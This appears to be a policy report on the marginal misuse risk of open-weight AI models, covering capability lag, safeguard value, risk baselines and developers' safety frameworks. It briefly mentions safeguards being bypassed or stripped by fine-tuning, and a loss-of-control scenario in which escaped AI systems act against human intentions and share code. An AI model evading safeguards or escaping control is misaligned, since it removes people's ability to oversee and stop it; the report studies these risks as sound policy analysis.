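### How released models lose value to attackers

An old model can still do everything it could do on release, but the best models move further ahead of it. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into a single score. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 141, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best closed models scored 169 by October 2026. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and the best closed models therefore grew from about 9 points to 28 in 14 months.

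Falling behind newer models matters much less when a released model's task stays the same than when the model has to get past something that also improves, such as a spam filter.

The largest models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires the combined memory of 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

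An attacker can rent the hardware or pay someone else to run the model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' own prices, versus about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. But a company that hosts the model may notice the misuse and close the account.

Attackers who want privacy can run a smaller model on their own computer. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. So for an attacker with only a home computer, the cost of hardware mostly adds to the wait for a given capability.

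Defenders can make an old model less useful to attackers by fixing the flaws it can exploit. These fixes take time to reach users, and publishing them can help attackers in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent versions of Firefox before users had received fixes that were already public. Many of the cameras and routers discussed earlier will never get a fix, so an old model remains useful against them.

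### The current capability lag

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka compared models by their scores on an index that combines many tests. The first public closed model to match the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

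The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October, was six to seven months behind closed models. Mantell and Stewart give its score as 160, between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

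Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months on long tasks, using data from the independent evaluator METR. Epoch AI tested whether models could work out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, which requires visual and spatial reasoning.

| Field | Lag | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
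| Overall | 4 months on average | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences come from measuring the lag on different days. The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

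The choice of measurement date may explain much of the disagreement about how far open models lag closed ones in cybersecurity. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, but Barry measured its lag in October. In August it was only about four or five months behind, which is close to the lag AISI found for the previous version, GLM-5.2, when comparing it with closed models by release date.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI considers an open-weight model to have caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If it had required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag it found would have been six months instead of four.

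The measured lag also depends on the tests used. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on those whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may put more effort into improving their scores on public tests. If so, public tests understate the lag. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short exercises in particular skills, but by almost seven on simulated attacks with many steps.

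Most of these estimates also leave out closed models that developers haven't released, so the true gap in ability may be wider. This matters little for substitution, because an attacker can't use an unreleased model. The relevant gap is how far open-weight models trail the closed models that outsiders can use.

It is also uncertain whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By Raschka's measure, however, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI also found that the gap was narrowing in cybersecurity, where open-weight models had been 6–10 months behind through most of 2025.

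### What safeguards achieve during the lag

The lag can be added to the misuse model. Let C(t) be the best closed model in month t and L the lag in months. If all closed models have safeguards, the best unguarded alternative is an open-weight model as capable as the best closed model was L months earlier:

U(t) = C(t − L)

Suppose that the harm people could do with the newest closed model, measured in units a month, rises by g every month. Suppose also that a safeguard blocks a share e of attempts, and that everyone it blocks switches to the best open-weight model. The formula for V then gives the harm that safeguards on every new closed model prevent each month:

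V = e × g × L

If e is 0.9 and g is 2, the safeguards prevent 5.4 units of harm a month when the lag L is 3 months, and 11.7 when it is 6.5 months. This continues as long as developers put safeguards on each new model, but the safeguards only cover the newest L months of capability, because open-weight models already match everything older. Attackers still get each new ability L months late, and the remaining harm keeps rising by 2 units a month.

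A safeguard on just one of these models loses its value as the open-weight models catch up. After t months, the model is only L − t months ahead of them, and after L months it has no lead left. Adding up the harm prevented in that time gives:

total harm prevented = e × g × L² ÷ 2

The total is 8.1 units for a 3-month lag and 38 units for a 6.5-month lag. Roughly doubling the lag makes the total almost five times as large because a longer lag makes the safeguard worth more at the start and makes it last longer.

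Both results assume that nobody offers an unguarded model as good as the best closed ones, which would in effect reduce L to zero.

How far open-weight models trail closed models in ability depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag in months. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If that length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. Faster progress therefore makes a safeguard on a closed model more valuable, even if the lag stays the same.

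### The head start with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time.

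Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's scores roughly support the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165. Defenders therefore had a head start of at least four months, and somewhat longer if GLM-5.3 is slightly less capable than Mythos Preview.

Giving defenders a head start can prevent some harm permanently, which the calculation above leaves out. Suppose a new model lets attackers do 100 units of harm in the first month, and this falls by 10% each month as defenders fix flaws. If attackers get the model immediately, they do 1,000 units of harm in total. If defenders have it to themselves for five months and fix flaws at the same rate, attackers start at 59 units a month and do 590 in total. If defenders did nothing during those five months, attackers would still do 1,000 units of harm, starting five months later.

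Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic and others suggested. In early October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

A wave of serious vulnerabilities then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) admits he is nervous about this view but largely keeps it. He expects attacks to become more frequent without a sudden jump in risk, and notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. If he is right, g is smaller than the warnings implied, and a lag of any given length is worth less.

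But by August, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, so the quiet weeks that followed don't show what would have happened after a leak in April.

### Tasks that older models can already do

Contrary to our assumption so far, a more capable model does not always let attackers do more harm. For some tasks, such as writing a convincing phishing email, a model only has to be good enough. Once open-weight models can do such a task, a better closed model gives attackers little extra help.

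A hypothetical group of attackers would do 20 units of harm a month with a model that can do the task and 10 without one. The safeguard blocks 90% of attempts, as in the earlier example.

| Best open-weight model | Harm prevented if everyone blocked would switch | Harm prevented if 30% would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Can't yet do the task | 9 units a month | 9 units a month |
| Can do the task | None | 2.7 units a month |

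If closed models have only just become able to do the task, the safeguard prevents 9 units a month until open-weight models catch up. With a lag of 6.5 months and 30% of blocked users giving up, it prevents about 73 units in the first year. If open-weight models could already do the task, it prevents only about 32, all from users who give up. If nobody gives up, it prevents about 59 units in the first case and none in the second.

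Refusing to help with a task that released models can already do may still be worthwhile, because casual users often give up. But refusing doesn't protect people from someone willing to download an old model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

One such model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written descriptions. The AI company Runway created it with funding from another company, Stability AI, and released it in October 2022. A month later, Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering explicit images out of the training data.

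People continued to use the old version to make explicit and abusive images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford researchers identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) described it as particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse material.

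In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported finding many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images. Parts of the dataset had been used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel later called for models that could still produce such images to be withdrawn. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, an earlier report by Stanford and the child safety group Thorn had found that open image models made it possible to create realistic abusive imagery.

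Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, 22 months after its release. The company called this a planned retirement of research models that it no longer actively maintained. The removal didn't affect copies people had already downloaded, and Civitai also hosted the model.

The usual ways in which models lose value gave little protection here. Newer models made better pictures, but the old one was good enough for these users, and its filtered successor was worse at what they wanted. The old model had about a billion parameters, so it could run on an ordinary gaming computer. A software update also cannot protect the people shown in such images.

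The filtering of version 2.0 could still protect ordinary users from explicit images they hadn't asked for. It did much less to stop people who wanted abusive images, because they could keep using version 1.5. The popularity of version 1.5 doesn't show how many of them would have given up without it, since some could have used another open model.

### Lawful users who depend on open-weight models

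Most people who use open-weight models mean no harm, but a model that gives bad advice or writes insecure code can still hurt them. A fix in the next version helps them only once they switch, and a company that has built products on the old version may take a long time to switch.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It covers Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant uses customised versions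 of Alibaba's Qwen models and handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts.

The committees' chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen write that once a foreign technology has spread, removing it takes years and costs taxpayers billions.

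Smalley presents this as a forecast for Chinese AI models. The chairmen say in their foreword that they see the same pattern emerging in AI, but their examples of slow removal are network equipment and drones. They say that replacement "can take months of work" for products built on an AI model. That is much slower than updating a closed model, but much faster than replacing a vehicle fleet.

Finding every place a model is used may be harder than replacing it. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

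Some companies choose open-weight models partly because the developer can't change or withdraw them. AISI lists this as a benefit, since a business can rely on the model to work the same way next year. Companies that have customised a model must repeat much of that work, and test the results, before moving to a safer version.

But a few companies account for a lot of use. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 interactions a day, or about 29 million a year, and Airbnb could move all of them to a safer model with one decision.

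However, companies can upgrade only if a better model is available to them. The chairmen report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American companies could keep running the copies they have, but they would have to change suppliers to get newer safeguards.

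## Choosing the baseline for marginal risk

A developer about to release a model can usually point to already available models that will help with some of the same crimes. Whether this makes the new model acceptable depends partly on the baseline used to measure its marginal risk.

### A six-step assessment of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much open models add to a given kind of misuse. In February 2024 they applied the steps to nonconsensual sexual images.

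| Step | Findings for non-consensual sexual images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made over 100,000 such images of women |
| Existing defences | Social media platforms can remove the images, and a charity coordinates removals across platforms |
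| Evidence of marginal risk | Users can train open models to depict a particular person, and non-experts then find them much easier to use than Photoshop |
| Ease of new defences | Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread, but a crackdown on versions made for this purpose is feasible |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | People will keep misusing released models even if future ones have robust safeguards |

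They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, where they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. That cybersecurity assessment is almost three years old and needs to be redone, because by the autumn of 2026 someone had broken into South Korean banks with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

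The argument for using existing tools as the baseline is that a restriction is valuable only to the extent that it prevents harm people couldn't already cause with those tools. For example, early language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found the models did not significantly improve access to the information an attacker would need. Restricting the models for that reason would have inconvenienced honest users and protected few people.

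Comparing a model with existing tools can also justify safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk.

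It is less clear what to do when evidence is missing. Six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed left the analysis incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that the gaps left these studies insufficient to show an added risk but didn't make them flawed. But policymakers can easily treat an unproven risk as no risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wanted governments to depart from existing rules only once they understood the marginal risks of AI. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to measure, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar arguments to delay regulation.

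The six steps also measure the effect of open models as a group, because the baseline is a world without any. A developer usually wants to know the effect of releasing one more. For sexual images, open models as a group made the problem much worse, but another image generator may add almost nothing while people can still get Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The choice between a pre-AI baseline (a world without modern AI models) and a post-AI baseline (a world that includes the riskiest ones available) can matter a lot, as a 2025 test shows. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge and troubleshooting in areas relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models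 from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b added little over a post-AI baseline. But the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a novice with any of these models had gained a lot over a pre-AI baseline, at least as far as the test could measure.

Both baselines are hard to apply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a form of the pre-AI baseline. It draws on historical frequencies, incident reports and experts to estimate each step of an attack carried out without language models, then estimates how much the models add. Estimating the baseline gets harder every year, because nobody can observe what criminals would be doing in 2026 with only the technology of 2023.

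Anyone using a post-AI baseline has to decide which models count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether a company should include its own earlier models or only those of competitors. If its own models count, a company can use its last release to justify the next one.

A moving baseline can become stricter over time. GovAI mentions a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard rises as trains get safer. A post-AI baseline follows the riskiest models available, so the standard falls as those models get riskier.

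Chen and Alaga, who drew the distinction in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. They don't ask developers to give up either baseline.

### How small increases add up

Suppose criminals steal $100 million a year with existing AI models, and a regulator allows any release that raises the total by no more than 10%. Five developers then release models that each raise it by 8%.

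| Release | Theft per year | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $108.0 million | 8% | 8% |
| Second | $116.6 million | 8% | 17% |
| Third | $126.0 million | 8% | 26% |
| Fourth | $136.0 million | 8% | 36% |
| Fifth | $146.9 million | 8% | 47% |

Every release passes, but theft ends up 47% higher than it started, and nine such releases would double it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially in this way if developers use existing models as the baseline. The second release would exceed the limit if it were measured against the original $100 million.

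A limit in dollars works slightly better than one in percentages. If the regulator allowed each release to add at most $10 million, it would stop the fourth, which adds $10.1 million. But critics of marginal risk point out that developers can get around a limit on single releases by making smaller, more frequent ones. A yearly limit on the total increase from all developers would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the allowance among them.

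Regulators could instead limit absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that in aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. That limit doesn't depend on how safe other companies' aircraft are. AI developers rarely work this way because, as GovAI explains, catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, which makes their absolute probability very hard to estimate. A comparison between two models can be meaningful even when nobody knows that probability.

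### Dividing the blame between identical models

With a post-AI baseline, a model's measured marginal risk also depends on when its developer releases it. Suppose thieves would steal $60 million a year without modern AI. Two developers release identical models without safeguards, and either model by itself would raise theft to $100 million a year.

| Method | Charged to the first model | Charged to the second model | Sum |
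|---|---|---|---|
| Post-AI baseline | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| Pre-AI baseline | $40 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Equal split | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |

The post-AI figures add up to the real increase in risk, but they attribute all of it to the model released first. The pre-AI figures don't depend on the order of release, but they add up to twice the real increase. Splitting the increase equally between the models avoids both problems. Each model's share is then the average of what it adds across the possible orders of release, which economists call the Shapley value.

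The equal split is better suited to assigning responsibility than to deciding on a release. If the first model is permanently available and every thief can use it, withholding the second prevents no theft, whatever share of the blame its developer would deserve for releasing it. Each developer's share also shrinks as more developers release models, so with ten identical models, each would be responsible for only $4 million.

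A similar problem arises in law. GovAI imagines a worker who breathes in asbestos at five companies' mines over a career, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

### Whether blocked users would switch

The second developer's marginal risk is zero only if anyone whom its safeguards would have blocked would do just as much harm with the first model. GovAI lists three conditions for this to be true of two equally capable models.

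An unguarded model belongs in the baseline only if attackers know that it exists and what it can do. GovAI questions whether they do, since an attacker may use the best-known model. If that model's developer drops its safeguards because an obscure rival model has none, the developer may help people who would never have found the rival.

Switching also has to be easy. GovAI thinks it usually is, but expects it to be harder when someone moves from a closed model to an open one, which may need hardware and technical skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Ordinary users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and publish the result for anyone to download. More people hear about a model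 over time, so the share who would switch to it is probably higher a year after release than on the first day.

Finally, attackers must gain nothing from using the two models together. GovAI considers this unlikely, because models have different strengths. In a two-step fraud, for example, one model might succeed at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while another has the reverse rates. If success at one step doesn't affect the other, either model alone completes the fraud 16% of the time. A fraudster who uses the better model for each step succeeds 64% of the time. Testers who scored the two models separately would find them equally dangerous and might conclude that the newer one added no risk.

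The claim can still be useful if all three conditions fail to some degree. If 90% of blocked users would switch and the models barely complement each other, the second model adds little. But according to GovAI, the companies that rely on the claim don't explain in their safety policies how they would check it. Dutch car thieves had plenty of unprotected cars to choose from, and many still didn't switch to them.

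### Accidents and loss of control

A safeguard's value in preventing accidents doesn't depend on whether anyone would switch to a model without it. Suppose two chatbots have 50 million users each, and bad health advice seriously harms 2 in every million users a year. Only the first company has installed a safeguard that halves that rate, so its chatbot harms 50 people a year and the other harms 100. If the first company removes the safeguard to match its competitor, its chatbot will also harm 100. The safeguard prevents those 50 additional injuries a year whatever the competitor does.

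Open weights also allow another kind of accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that customising a model with harmless data can unintentionally erode its safeguards. An assessment limited to how the model could help attackers would miss this risk.

Marginal risk is also a poor fit for loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that such scenarios have no baseline, because they could not happen without AI. GovAI adds that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

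Two of the main frameworks for open models leave out the risk of losing control of AI. Kapoor and colleagues call AI takeover scenarios speculative and set them aside. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* omits loss of control because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes the risk worse than closed release does. A low marginal risk under either framework therefore doesn't rule out a risk of loss of control.

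### Whether other developers' conduct is an excuse

Critics of marginal risk object that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. If every developer used that excuse, they argue, the total risk could be unacceptable to everyone, and developers would have less reason to cooperate in reducing it.

They add that dividing the risk among companies doesn't make each company's share small. Only three to ten companies build the most advanced models, depending on how one counts. If each accounts for between a tenth and a third of the total risk, and that risk includes a serious chance of human extinction, each company's share is still far too high.

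One reply is that several developers can make the same catastrophe likely even if each adds little to the risk. Suppose, for example, that each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
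|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the total, while a third of the total would be almost 30. Dividing the total equally, as the critics do, therefore overstates what one company could achieve by stopping alone. The overstatement is even greater if all developers use the same technology, since a flaw in it would probably make all their systems unsafe.

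But the third developer's contribution is small only because the other two have already made catastrophe so likely. If each had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, the third would add 0.88 points, almost as much as the first developer's 0.90. In the original case, any of the three could claim to add 2.88 points, although the risk would be zero if all of them stopped. A developer that believed these figures would want to stop if it trusted the others to stop too. The calculation is therefore a better argument for an agreement among developers than for letting each continue.

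Another reply is that companies build advanced AI because they expect to improve the chances of a good outcome, not because they think their marginal risk is small. That may be their motive, but the critics object to the use of marginal risk in official policies, where it can justify risks that would otherwise be unacceptable.

### The cost of ignoring existing models

Defenders of the post-AI baseline answer that ignoring existing models adds little safety and places a real burden on users. The safeguard in the earlier example prevents 9 units of harm a month while no open-weight model can do a certain task, and 2.7 units once one can. Suppose it also refuses many honest requests, which harms users by the equivalent of 5 units a month. The safeguard is then worth having only until an open-weight model can do the task. A developer that used only a pre-AI baseline would still credit it with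 preventing 9 units and would keep it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* warns that fixed historical standards could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also concedes that a moving baseline may let risk rise gradually, and it doesn't choose between the two. The forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would all benefit from looser standards, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

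The defenders are right that a developer should count existing models when it decides whether a safeguard is worth adding today. But their argument requires the developer to know that another model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. GovAI doubts that companies can establish this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It would have had even less information about a competitor's model.

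### How a release weakens later safeguards

The defenders' argument is weaker for decisions about whether to release a model's weights, because a release also affects safeguards that don't exist yet.

Suppose a closed model and a new open-weight model are equally useful for a crime, and neither has safeguards. On release day, the open-weight model seems to add nothing because criminals can already use the closed one. A few months later, the closed model's developer adds a safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts, and 70% of the people it blocks switch to the best unguarded model. As in the earlier misuse example, a criminal does 20 units of harm a month with the closed model, 16 with the best older open-weight model and 10 without a model.

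Without the new release, the safeguard would have prevented 5.22 units of harm a month. With it, people who switch can still do 20 units of harm, so the safeguard prevents only 2.7. The release therefore adds 2.52 units of harm a month, although a comparison on release day put its marginal risk at zero.

That comparison treated both models as permanently available, but only the open-weight one was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a "slippery slope" to decide whether to release each open-weight model by comparing it with earlier ones.

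The same loss occurs when the closed model already has the safeguard, if assessors compare only the two models' capabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the GLM developer Zhipu co-wrote under its other name, Z.AI, reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. It recommends standardised tests for models that only match them. But in this example, an open-weight model that matches a guarded closed model removes almost half the value of the closed model's safeguard. Assessors should therefore compare a new open-weight model with what attackers can get out of the closed model despite its safeguards.

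How long this added harm lasts depends on other developers. If someone else would have released an equally capable open-weight model three months later, the release adds 2.52 units of harm a month for three months, or about 7.6 in total. If everyone else would have held back, the harm continues for as long as the model remains useful to criminals. A developer may be right to predict that someone else will release an equivalent model soon, but that prediction becomes less reliable the further its own model is ahead of other open-weight models.

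OpenAI says in its safety policy, as quoted by GovAI, that another developer's less guarded model could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a poorly guarded model could reduce the value of everyone else's safeguards.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people train it further and connect it to new tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers test how much a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, and test again after any important change to the model or the way they release it. Developers can't take back weights they have already released, but they can use later tests to inform the next release.

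### What an assessment could report

For misuse, an assessment could report marginal risk against both baselines, because each applies to some of the people a safeguard blocks. For those who switch to the best unguarded model, the safeguard removes only what the new model adds to it, which is the marginal risk against a post-AI baseline. For those who give up, it removes everything the new model would have added, which is roughly the marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline. If e is the share of attempts that the safeguard blocks and q the share of blocked users who switch, the earlier formula for its value becomes:

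V = e × [q × post-AI marginal risk + (1 − q) × pre-AI marginal risk]

In the misuse example, the closed model adds 4 units a month to what a criminal can do with the best unguarded model, and 10 units a month to what he can do without one. When e is 90%, the safeguard's value depends on q as follows.

| Share of blocked users who switch | Harm prevented now | Harm prevented once an unguarded model catches up |
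|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3 units | 4.5 units |
| 70% | 5.2 units | 2.7 units |
| 90% | 4.1 units | 0.9 units |

The developer should therefore also report the capability lag for the task in question, since it determines how soon the figures in the right column replace those in the middle. The December 2026 estimate of a three-month overall lag may be misleading for a model whose main danger is in cyberattacks, where open-weight models have trailed by longer.

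The share of users expected to switch should be estimated as a range. In the example, raising the share from 50% to 90% reduces the safeguard's present value by about a third, but its value after the lag by four-fifths.

Developers of closed models could get some evidence by watching what users do after a refusal, for example whether they reword the request, drop it or close their account. Developers can't see whether someone who leaves switches to another model. Researchers could study that, perhaps by following online forums where people discuss unguarded models in the months before and after a major developer tightens its safeguards.

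Someone outside the companies would have to keep a running total of the risk added since a fixed date, because one developer's assessment can't show the combined effect of all the releases. For accidents, a developer could leave out other companies' models and report how many people use its own model and how often it harms them.

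## How company policies and laws count other developers' models

Most of the largest AI developers have published a safety framework, which is a policy setting out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they add in response. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published one. GovAI found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured the risk of their own models partly against what competitors had released.

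### OpenAI's clause on less guarded competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical one.

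One section covers the possibility that another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
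- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one, but the clause also requires the competitor's safeguards to be weaker than OpenAI's.

The promise to stay more protective requires little of OpenAI if the competitor has no safeguards. In the earlier example of two equally capable models, 70% of blocked users switch to the unguarded one, and a safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts prevents 2.7 units of harm a month. A safeguard that blocks only 10% is also more protective than none, but it prevents 0.3 units. How much protection the clause requires therefore depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase in risk, and the clause gives no figure for that.

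Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. An internal committee judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and one of the four factors it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging publicly when this factor plays a part. A competitor's poorly safeguarded model could therefore influence which safeguards the committee accepts without anyone outside the company knowing.

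### Fixed and moving baselines in the same policy

OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous without considering competitors' models. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, even if other models already offer that help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses a fixed comparison for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, with only the best AI models of 2023.

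This is a sensible way to combine the two baselines. The company judges a model's danger against the fixed baseline, so the model still counts as dangerous after competitors catch up, and uses the moving baseline only to decide how to respond. If a company used a moving baseline for both, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stop counting as dangerous once another model could do the same.

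According to GovAI, Meta's framework of February 2025 classed a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models would be critical, since either could replace the other. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

Microsoft and Amazon also judge a model's abilities against what is already available. Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models in that comparison. Amazon refers to "publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other AI models.

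Google DeepMind's policy is closer to OpenAI's. In February 2025 the company said that whether it adopted some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but kept the option of applying lower security to a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Flynn, King and Dragan's (2025) announcement of the September version has an update dated April 17, 2026. The other companies may also have changed their wording since 2025.

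### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It included a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The company might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it might lower its safeguards. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI's later clause, this one let Anthropic act on a forecast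 of what another developer would do.

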